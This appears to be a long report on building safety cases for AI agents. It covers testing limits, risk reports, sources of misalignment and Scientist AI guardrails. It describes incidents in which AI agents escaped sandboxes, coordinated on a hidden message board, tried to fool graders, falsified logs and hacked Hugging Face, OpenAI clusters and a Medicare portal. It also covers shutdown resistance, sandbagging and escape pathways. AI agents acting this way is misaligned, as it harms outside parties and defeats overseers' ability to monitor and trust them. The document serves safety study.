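|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 0.1 |

A thousand trials without a severe failure are still consistent with one severe failure in every 333 tasks. To show that it should expect no more than one severe failure a year, the developer would need clean trials equal to three years of use. If one severe failure occurs during testing, the developer would need more trials, about 4.7 million in total to support a claim of one in a million.

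Three million trials may be within a large company's reach. If each takes four hours, 10,000 agents running at once could finish in 50 days. The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the trials are independent and represent real use, and trials of agents usually meet neither condition.

Trials are independent if the result of one tells you nothing about the result of the next. Nobody writes three million separate tasks, so testers might write 3,000 and have a computer produce 1,000 variants of each. If the variants of a task always succeed or fail together, the developer has tested only 3,000 independent cases, and the bound is one in 1,000. More computing power helps only if it produces tasks that differ in ways that could change the result.

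Trials are representative if they resemble the work the agent will meet. Clymer and colleagues identify two reasons they may not. The setting can change after testing, for instance because millions of users search harder for ways round the rules than a small team of testers did. Testers may also miss rare inputs that cause disastrous behaviour. Suppose one real task in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and the agent fails severely on a tenth of those. It would then fail severely on one task in 100,000, or 1,000 times a year at 100 million tasks a year, yet all three million trials could be free of severe failures.

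Another problem with testing agents is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, trials will consistently overstate its safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, offers no guarantees about misaligned models, partly because they may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Even if a model doesn't recognize a test, trials differ from deployment because testers usually have to replace real money and networks with imitations. A trial also counts as clean only if the people or programs checking the results would have noticed a failure. If they miss half of the severe failures, the developer needs twice as many trials.

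The same calculation applies to aircraft. Proving a rate of one failure per billion flight-hours through test flights alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one plane. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers instead call an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, with testing as one step among many.

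A developer can do the equivalent for an agent by combining two arguments. If the agent attempts sabotage in fewer than one task in 1,000, and reviewers miss fewer than one attempt in 1,000, the rate of undetected sabotage is below one in a million. Each claim needs only about 3,000 clean trials, though confidence in the combined claim is somewhat lower than in either one alone. However, the rates can be multiplied only if the two failures are unrelated. An agent that attempts sabotage only when it expects reviewers to miss it would make both defences fail together. The developer therefore also needs evidence that the two defences fail for different reasons.

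### Doubts about the method

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers start too late. In established practice, engineers begin the case during design. They remove hazards where they can, reduce those that remain, and record who has accepted the risk that is left. AI researchers, in this view, tend to test a finished model and call it safe because they found nothing wrong. A developer that started earlier would record, for example, why it trained the model on certain biological data and what it did about the result.

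Feakins and colleagues also find weak reasoning in published examples. In one sketch of a safety case, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. They conclude that AI developers can't cite the record of other industries as a reason to trust their own safety cases unless they use the methods that worked in those industries.

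The point about timing is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on the decision to deploy. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who had already advised developers to begin the case during development and update it after release, although Feakins and colleagues find that discussion too brief. The York researchers also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that independent experts write a "risk case" explaining why the system might be dangerous, which reviewers would read alongside the developer's case. British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. This precedent doesn't address the reason for the proposal, which is that developers leave out hazards and reviewers may not notice. An inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod raised a similar concern.

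Ziosi and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether safety cases suit AI at all, and leave it open. Engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out hazards that nobody has thought of, so a well-organised document might create a false sense of safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

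Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development, and that he is criticizing safety cases done badly. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners consider them effective. Their best answer to the doubts about using safety cases for AI is that the difficulty of writing a convincing one is informative. If nobody can make a good argument that an advanced system is safe, the developer shouldn't deploy it.

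This answer seems right, but it depends on the company being willing to stop. A developer under commercial pressure could instead publish what it knows about the risk without promising to stay below a limit.

### Safety cases and risk reports

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risk its models pose. It can contain the same tests and much of the same reasoning as a safety case, but the developer need not claim that the risk is below a fixed level.

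Anthropic's policy has moved from one approach towards the other. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out the protections needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. A later version required an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels once models passed a certain threshold.

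In October 2025 Anthropic tried out such a document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The team called it a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply a claim to have achieved "a specific pre-determined level of risk". They described the level of risk they believed existed, and judged the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible.

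By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had passed the threshold for an affirmative case. Later that month it rewrote the policy and required regular risk reports. The current version commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence and the protections, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

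Anthropic no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic still recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at high capability levels. It will hold itself to a similar standard if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

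The argument about competitors may be correct, but it changes what a reader can check. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated the overall risk from a model called Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In a safety case, the developer would have to compare that increase with a limit it had set beforehand, and the case would fail if the limit were crossed. In a risk report, the company can accept the increase if it judges the benefits large enough.

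One practical advantage of risk reports is that a developer can admit a problem without having to declare its product unsafe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of the reports but came to welcome them because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. Readers can use such disclosures to build or challenge a safety case, but they have to supply the limit on acceptable risk that the company left out.

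## Identify how the agent could cause severe harm

A safety case covers only the hazards the developer has identified, so the developer's next step is to list the risk pathways, the sequences of events by which the agent's actions could lead to severe harm. The pathways below start with an action by the agent that nobody wanted. Harm that people intend, such as an attack by a criminal customer, needs a separate argument.

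A developer can look for ways the agent could cause severe harm by working forwards or backwards. Working forwards means taking each affordance in the inventory and asking what could happen if the agent used it badly. The imaginary research agent can edit shared code, for instance, so it could break a program that other teams rely on. Working backwards means starting from a severe outcome and asking what would have to happen first. For the company to release a dangerous model by mistake, its safety tests would have to give a wrong result, and an agent that writes those tests could cause one. A developer needs both methods, because working backwards finds only severe harms that somebody already fears, and working forwards can find harms nobody had thought of but also turns up many trivial ones.

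Knowing why the agent would cause harm also helps. *Risk Areas*, a guide to the safety of advanced AI, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes, where a system causes harm without realizing it. It also includes structural risks, which come from many agents interacting when no single one is at fault. A developer can estimate the risk of mistakes from reliability tests, but misalignment is harder to anticipate because the agent may be working competently.

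### Where misaligned action comes from

The simplest cause is goal misspecification, in which someone states the agent's goal incorrectly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from about a decade ago. An agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course as its developers intended, because collecting targets earned reward.

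More careful wording helps, but Bengio and colleagues doubt it can solve the problem. They compare it to drafting a law without loopholes. Nobody can list every case where an action would be wrong, and people who stand to gain from a loophole will work hard to find one. A more capable agent searches more thoroughly, so a loophole that was harmless with one model may cause harm with the next.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct instruction, which is called goal misgeneralization. The agent behaves as intended throughout training and testing because the wrong goal happens to produce the same behaviour there, and the difference appears only when the setting changes. For example, OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It later found agents without that tool improvising their own channels to reach agents on unrelated tasks,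 and it believes the habit generalized from the official training. When an agent can reach only agents on its own task, it behaves the same whether it has learned to cooperate with those agents or with any agent it can find. This isn't a pure example of goal misgeneralization, because training also rewarded some of the improvised contact once it had appeared.

Reward tampering is a third cause. During training, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent can raise its score by doing the work or by finding a shortcut that the scorer accepts (reward hacking). It can also try to take control of the scoring itself (reward tampering). OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software, but broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. This was reward hacking,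 because the scorer worked as designed and gave the stolen copy full marks. In July 2026, other OpenAI agents went further and tried to interfere with the program that would grade them.

Bengio and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the best strategy for maximizing reward, where feasible, is to tamper with the reward and then stay in operation to keep collecting it. The result describes an ideal maximizer and doesn't establish that training produces one.

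The last cause is a subgoal that helps with many different goals. If someone switches the research agent off overnight, it can't finish its experiment, so staying on is useful to it, just as it would be if the agent were booking a holiday or curing a disease. More money, computing power and access also help with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, conclude that subgoals such as self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal the agent starts with.

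### How far the argument about subgoals goes

This argument is a large part of the case for expecting catastrophe from agents that nobody designed to be hostile. It assumes that the agent chooses actions by how well they advance a goal, recognizes that shutdown would interfere with that goal, has some way to prevent shutdown, and gains more than it loses by resisting.

A simple inequality shows why the last assumption matters. Let *V* be the value the agent places on finishing its task, *p* its chance of finishing if it keeps running, *r* the chance that resisting shutdown works, and *c* the downside it sees in resisting, including any aversion to disobeying. If shutdown would prevent the agent from finishing, it does better by resisting whenever *r* × *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. With no aversion to disobeying and no other downside, *c* is zero and any chance that resisting lets it finish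 is enough, which is why the argument seems to apply to every goal.

Developers, however, train models to accept instructions, which raises *c*. If *V* is 1 and *p* is 0.8, an agent with a 10% chance of resisting successfully would stay obedient as long as *c* was above 0.08. For a more capable agent with a 90% chance, *c* would have to exceed 0.72. Training that keeps a weak agent obedient could therefore be far too little for a strong one.

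One objection is that trained models may not weigh up outcomes like this. They may follow habits picked up in training, such as stopping when told to, without calculating whether to do so. The argument shows that self-preservation would be useful to the agent, but not that the agent will pursue it. Another objection is that most tasks end soon, and an agent that has to deliver a report tonight has little use for power next year. This is a good reason to doubt that a short task would lead to a long campaign for control, but this reason weakens as developers give agents work lasting weeks.

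A developer might also try to make obedience part of the goal, so that resisting shutdown would count as failure. This would work if the agent learned exactly that goal, but the developer might misspecify it or the agent might misgeneralize it.

Experiments give mixed results. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown to continue a task. Some OpenAI models interfered even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction, and Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it. Each experiment had 100 runs, so no resistance in any of them suggests a rate below about 3%. These models are all old now, but if self-preservation followed merely from having a goal, they should have behaved much more alike. Calling these subgoals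 "likely whatever the goal" is too strong for the evidence. A developer should treat them as a hazard that grows with the length of the task and the agent's means.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Explaining why an agent might misbehave doesn't identify what it would do. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight pathways by which one of the company's own models, given powerful affordances inside an organisation, could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions and so make great harm more likely later.

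| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Holding back on safety research | Work below its real ability on safety research generally, so that progress slows |
| Sabotaging particular safety research | Pick out specific projects and spoil them, for example by altering a result |
| Planting flaws in code | Leave hidden weaknesses that a later misaligned model could use |
| Poisoning training data | Change what future models learn from, so that they turn out misaligned |
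| Escaping | Copy itself to outside computers and run there without supervision |
| Running rogue inside the company | Keep operating unnoticed on the developer's own computers |
| Sabotaging other AI developers | Undermine research at another well-funded AI company |
| Undermining governments | Distort decisions inside a major government |

Most of these eight weaken protection against a later disaster rather than causing one. Five concern research and development at AI companies, which makes sense for a developer whose models do much of its research.

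Anthropic judges the risk from misalignment outside these eight pathways to be low, mainly because it thought carefully about how misalignment could play out and found only these. One company's search, even a sincere one, can't show how much it missed. The report does treat unlisted pathways as a separate part of the total risk, which is better than assuming there are none.

A developer could roughly estimate how many pathways to severe harm it has missed by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Suppose one team finds 20 pathways and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the pathways on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all pathways, which puts the total at around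 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams don't share blind spots. Two teams from the same company probably do, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate of missing pathways too low.

Real incidents are a better check because they don't depend on anyone's imagination. The summer of 2026 supplied several.

### The Hugging Face break-in

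In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI uses the test to measure how well its models can hack, and it had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full ability.

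Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it from reaching the internet or other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The trouble began two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking for it on a server that supplied software to all the sandboxes. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way onto the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May. On June 27, security staff traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' activity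 took the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The board was back within about a day. An agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking for help. The agent may well have been right, since ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

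METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI to reconstruct what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the board by July 13 and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, inferred that the grader would make this check, and spent the next few days trying to fool it.

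The agents organised this work on a large scale. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of theirs. Some groups tried to replace the programs they were meant to hack with easier ones, and others tried to interfere with the grader or with the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, though all the falsifications they found were small trials.

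The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On July 10 an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part overall. Many stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until July 20, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings.

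#### How much harm it did

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and took four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data. *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions. This is a serious crime by ordinary standards, but it falls far short of the thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage that would count as a catastrophe in a safety case.

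The intrusion could have been worse, and it wasn't partly because the agents showed some restraint. One agent noticed that it held a credential with which it could delete Hugging Face's running machines. It wrote that this posed huge ethical risks and left the machines alone, but it carried on with the rest of the intrusion. A developer can't base a safety case on such restraint without evidence that it is reliable.

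#### Why the agents did it

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the models had become "hyperfocused" and gone to "extreme lengths" to get the test's solution. Wijk and colleagues came to a different view after sorting the reasons that 100 agents, all of which joined during the busiest hour, gave in their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts.

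| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it directly | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, so the table doesn't show which one mattered most. The main reason was to understand the scorer for about 60% of agents, and to find solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. An AI model classified the reasons and the investigators didn't check its work in detail, so the exact figures are weak evidence. OpenAI's August account still treats the search for solutions as a primary reason. Under both explanations the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the remedies differ. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, keeping answers off the internet wouldn't have stopped them.

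The agents understood what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another hesitated to do unauthorised harm, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, although no agent had the authority to give permission.

This behaviour partly supports the argument about subgoals. Two-thirds of the sampled agents were interested in credentials and infrastructure in themselves, often with no clear idea of how these would help. But many agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which seems inconsistent with self-preservation. They had often concluded that their own tasks would fail anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

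OpenAI had wrongly expected the sandboxes to keep the agents apart and agents with impossible tasks to fail quietly. According to its analysis, four patterns combined: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. OpenAI found that complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research said in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) that cheating outside hacking tests was the more worrying sign, just as it would be more worrying if a pupil cheated in every class rather than only in computing.

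The outside inquiry was narrow. The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which also set the period they covered, ending on July 13. They couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, and they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Readers commenting on LessWrong's posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these limits, and one argued that a report OpenAI could redact should not count as independent. The investigators disclosed all of this themselves and stand by their conclusions. Their evidence is strong on what the agents did that week. Their remit did not cover how training made the agents willing to do it, so OpenAI's is the only account of that.

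### The actions on OpenAI's own research computers

Hugging Face shut the agents out, but agents in the same hacking test went on to target OpenAI's internal systems from July 13 to July 19. Two separate groups got in on the last day.

One group escaped the machine that should have confined it and reached other connected systems. The other ran on a different internal model from the same family as Astra. It came across material that earlier agents had left behind, used it to regain administrator access to the software server, and then took full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. It also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI later said, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents had built on other agents' work that day to run commands on its research computers,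 change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. This suggests that the agents were still trying to get a better score.

An alert on July 19 finally led OpenAI to the agents. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began rebuilding the cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or its products, so the direct harm was mostly repair work and lost research time.

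The potential harm was greater than at Hugging Face. An agent that controls the computers on which a company tests its models could alter safety results or keep itself running, and both are on Anthropic's list. Contrary to expectation, a run's effects continued after the run ended. A developer that assesses each run separately would have missed the hazard, because the second group started with access it had not gained itself.

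### Medicare and Anthropic's evaluations

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent should not have entered a government system, whatever its task was. The delay was also a failure, because the owner of a breached system can't limit the damage or warn anyone until it knows about the breach. A pathway should therefore cover what happens after the agent's last action, including who finds out and when.

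OpenAI isn't the only developer affected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents given test tasks escaped their sandboxes to cheat. Here too, the developer wrongly expected the sandbox to contain the agents. An escape of this kind always harms the test, because the score no longer measures what the developer thinks it does. Any further harm depends on what the agent can reach from outside the sandbox. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, which makes it hard to blame one company's carelessness. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many tasks the agents did in total.

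### What the eight pathways leave out

None of the four cases fits Anthropic's list neatly.

| Incident | Nearest pathway | What the pathway misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Sabotaging other AI developers | The agents were after a better score, and an outside company suffered for it |
| OpenAI's research computers | Running rogue inside the company | Agents inherited access from earlier ones |
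| Medicare portal | Undermining governments | A breach can harm a public body without influencing any decision |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Escaping | An agent can leave its sandbox without copying the model anywhere |

Anthropic could fairly reply that its list covers catastrophes and that none of these incidents was a catastrophe. The list also describes where a pathway ends, and an agent pursuing only a high score might never go that far. But the agents gained access, pooled what they found and tried to falsify records, the same early steps a more dangerous agent would need. They had no apparent plan beyond passing a test. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators and published in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

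A developer can use this to improve its own list. For the imaginary research agent, it should add a pathway in which the agent attacks an outside system to finish a task or cheat on it. Another should cover copies that are supposed to work separately but share access, or a copy that picks up what an earlier one left behind. Each entry should also name the first step that someone could observe, such as an unexpected message between sandboxes, because OpenAI's staff saw that step in May and did not recognize it as a first step. Some of these pathways depend on a single affordance that the task may not need, such as a server that every sandbox can write to.

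## Ask whether a less autonomous system would do the job

Safety engineers try to remove a hazard before they guard against it. A factory that can clean its parts with water instead of a toxic solvent doesn't need masks, or evidence that its staff wear them. A developer can do the same with an agent by giving it less autonomy or fewer affordances than planned and checking whether it can still do the work. The safety case then doesn't need to cover any risk pathway this removes.

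Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting what a system knows, what it can act on and how far ahead it can plan. A developer can also require a person's approval for consequential steps, or build a system with no agency. The table applies each choice to the imaginary research agent, whose job is to find out whether removing duplicate documents from training data would produce a better model.

| Design choice | What the company changes | Risk it removes | What it costs |
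|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower domain | Uses a model that knows only data cleaning and small training runs | Skilled attacks on other systems | Staff handle unfamiliar faults; each new kind of task needs another model |
| Fewer affordances | Gives the agent a read-only copy of the data, and no internet, staff chat or subagents | Damage to the original data; attacks on outsiders, if the isolation holds | Staff fetch missing software; the agent does one thing at a time |
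| Shorter plans | Splits the job into four stages and starts each with a fresh agent | Schemes and errors that build up over days | Three handovers; a crash at night waits until morning |
| Approval | Has a person approve deletions, large runs and changes to shared code | Irreversible mistakes that the person recognizes | Reviewers' time, and delays while the agent waits |
| No agency | Asks a system how likely the cleaned data is to help | Any unwanted action by the system itself | A person spends two days on the experiment |

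### What the restrictions do to the experiment

A developer can narrow a model by training it on limited data, or by using a generalist model to train a smaller one for a single job. Telling a generalist to stick to data cleaning doesn't narrow it, because the model keeps its other abilities. Narrowing suits tasks such as driving better than writing and repairing training code. An agent that can do the latter has many of the skills it would need to attack other systems, so narrowing it would weaken its hacking ability without removing it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that several narrow systems could collude.

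Removing affordances interferes less with the work here, since the experiment needs little besides data and processors. However, the company has to supply everything the task needs. OpenAI's agents started their message board after one of them couldn't reach a file, and an agent without a necessary program may likewise look for a way out of its sandbox.

Shorter plans reduce what an agent could gain by resisting shutdown, because its task ends within hours anyway. This works only if little carries over between stages. If each new agent reads the last one's notes, an error or a scheme can pass from one to the next, much as OpenAI's agents inherited access from earlier ones. The researcher could write the handover notes instead, which would take perhaps half an hour each time.

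The time needed for approval depends on how many steps count as consequential. If the agent takes 500 actions and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the review takes more than eight hours, about half the time a skilled person would need for the whole experiment. If only ten actions need approval and each takes five minutes, the review takes 50 minutes. Choosing those ten is difficult because a series of routine-looking steps can also do harm. Reviewers may also miss some of the bad steps they see.

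The fair comparison for a less autonomous system is how people use agents now. OpenAI's researchers already step in on many of the longer tasks, so a company's staff already spend some of the time that approvals would take.

Giving up agency is the biggest loss because the system could no longer run the experiment, which is most of the work. But sometimes a prediction is enough. If a system the researcher trusted gave a 97% chance that cleaning the data would help, the researcher might clean it and skip the experiment.

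### How Scientist AI would answer a question

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a less autonomous system called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the evidence, and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

The system keeps multiple theories and weights each one by how well it predicts the evidence and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight. Suppose there are only two theories about duplicate documents. Theory A is that they waste training time. Theory B is that people copy good documents more often than bad ones, so duplicates give the model extra practice on useful material. B takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of A's weight, but it gives the results of earlier experiments three times the probability that A does. The relative weights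 are then 1 for A and 0.75 for B, or about 57% and 43%.

If cleaning the data has a 90% chance of helping under theory A and a 20% chance under theory B, the overall chance is 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.2, or about 60%. A system that used only theory A would have answered 90%. Averaging matters for safety when one plausible theory predicts that an action is harmless and another predicts a disaster, because the system's answer still accounts for the possible disaster.

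Most text records what people say, which may be false or self-serving. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a step called contextualization. If a blogger writes that duplicates always harm a model, the training data would record who made the claim and when, and the system would have to estimate whether it was true. Measurements and proofs would go in as facts. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio compares today's training to training an actor, who imitates or pleases people, and this approach to training a psychologist, who tries to explain what people say. The 2026 paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

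That paper also renames the parts as an Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and a Predictor, which estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that only the Predictor has to be neutral, and that the Explainer can produce misleading arguments as long as the Predictor checks them.

### Why its designers expect it to have no goals

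Today's language models can pick up goals from imitating people and from later training on people's ratings. Contextualization is meant to prevent the first. To prevent the second, the designers require "consequence invariance", which means training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. Its score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of data.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with the example of a World Cup player for Brazil who wants to predict the result correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the prediction come true. A system rewarded in training when its predictions came true in the world would have a similar incentive to interfere. The Predictor would get no such reward, and it would keep no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a plan.

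It would still need to account for the effects of its own answers, since a forecast of a bank's collapse could cause one. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking it what would happen if it gave a particular answer, whether or not it would give that answer. They say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately remains an open problem.

Training might also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, a limit on the chance of this:

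chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Training starts from a random network. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors that random networks would contain at any one level of training error, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The authors argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, such as underestimating the danger of every step in an attack. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training favours harm. Neither number comes from measurements of a real system.

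The rarity of dangerous Predictors is only limited reassurance, because good predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. The argument therefore depends heavily on *C*, and in particular on whether training for accuracy could favour dangerous networks by accident. This might happen if a goal-seeking process formed inside the network, gave sensible explanations and distorted only the answers that matter for safety. The authors reply that such a process would either show up in the explanations or increase the training error. They accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so they haven't fully solved the problem of finding out what it knows. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the more limited claim that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

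Even if all of this holds, an honest Predictor can make mistakes. The proof covers harm that a good reasoner could foresee from the available data, and the Predictor would miss a hazard that is absent from that data. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, inputs designed to mislead the system, or agents that people build on top of it.

### Screening an agent's actions

Bengio and colleagues think companies may build generalist agents despite the risks, so they also designed Scientist AI to work as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones.

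Suppose the research agent proposes to delete the original data to free up space. Before the command runs, the guardrail estimates a 4% chance of serious harm with the deletion and a 0.1% chance without it. If the increase exceeds a limit that people have set, the software blocks the command and prompts the researcher for a decision. The 2026 paper measures the increase in odds rather than percentage points, so the guardrail is strictest about actions that make a remote danger realistic. Here the odds of harm rise about 42-fold, whereas a rise from 50% to 54% would increase them by only 17%.

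Scientist AI would check its own answers in the same way. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

A guardrail has to recognize danger but doesn't have to act in the world, so it can work without goals. Bengio compares it to a prison guard, who must not be deceptive even if the prisoner is. This is a good reason not to use one agent to guard another. However, Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a cleverer agent might find a harmful action that looked safe to the guardrail. Guardrails would then have to improve whenever agents did. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, which still needs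 independent verification and operational controls.

### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported a staff of about 40. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and evaluating core components.

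The published results are mostly designs and arguments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal safety argument, says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero's research page describes one experimental study, which found that existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. That study is relevant to whether a model might notice it is being trained, but it did not test Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues say they are evaluating each component at increasing scale.

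Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. This guardrail may not have the safety properties that the formal argument describes. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues proposed to make the short-term version by further training an existing frontier model, which would already have learned by imitating people. They would train only the long-term version from scratch.

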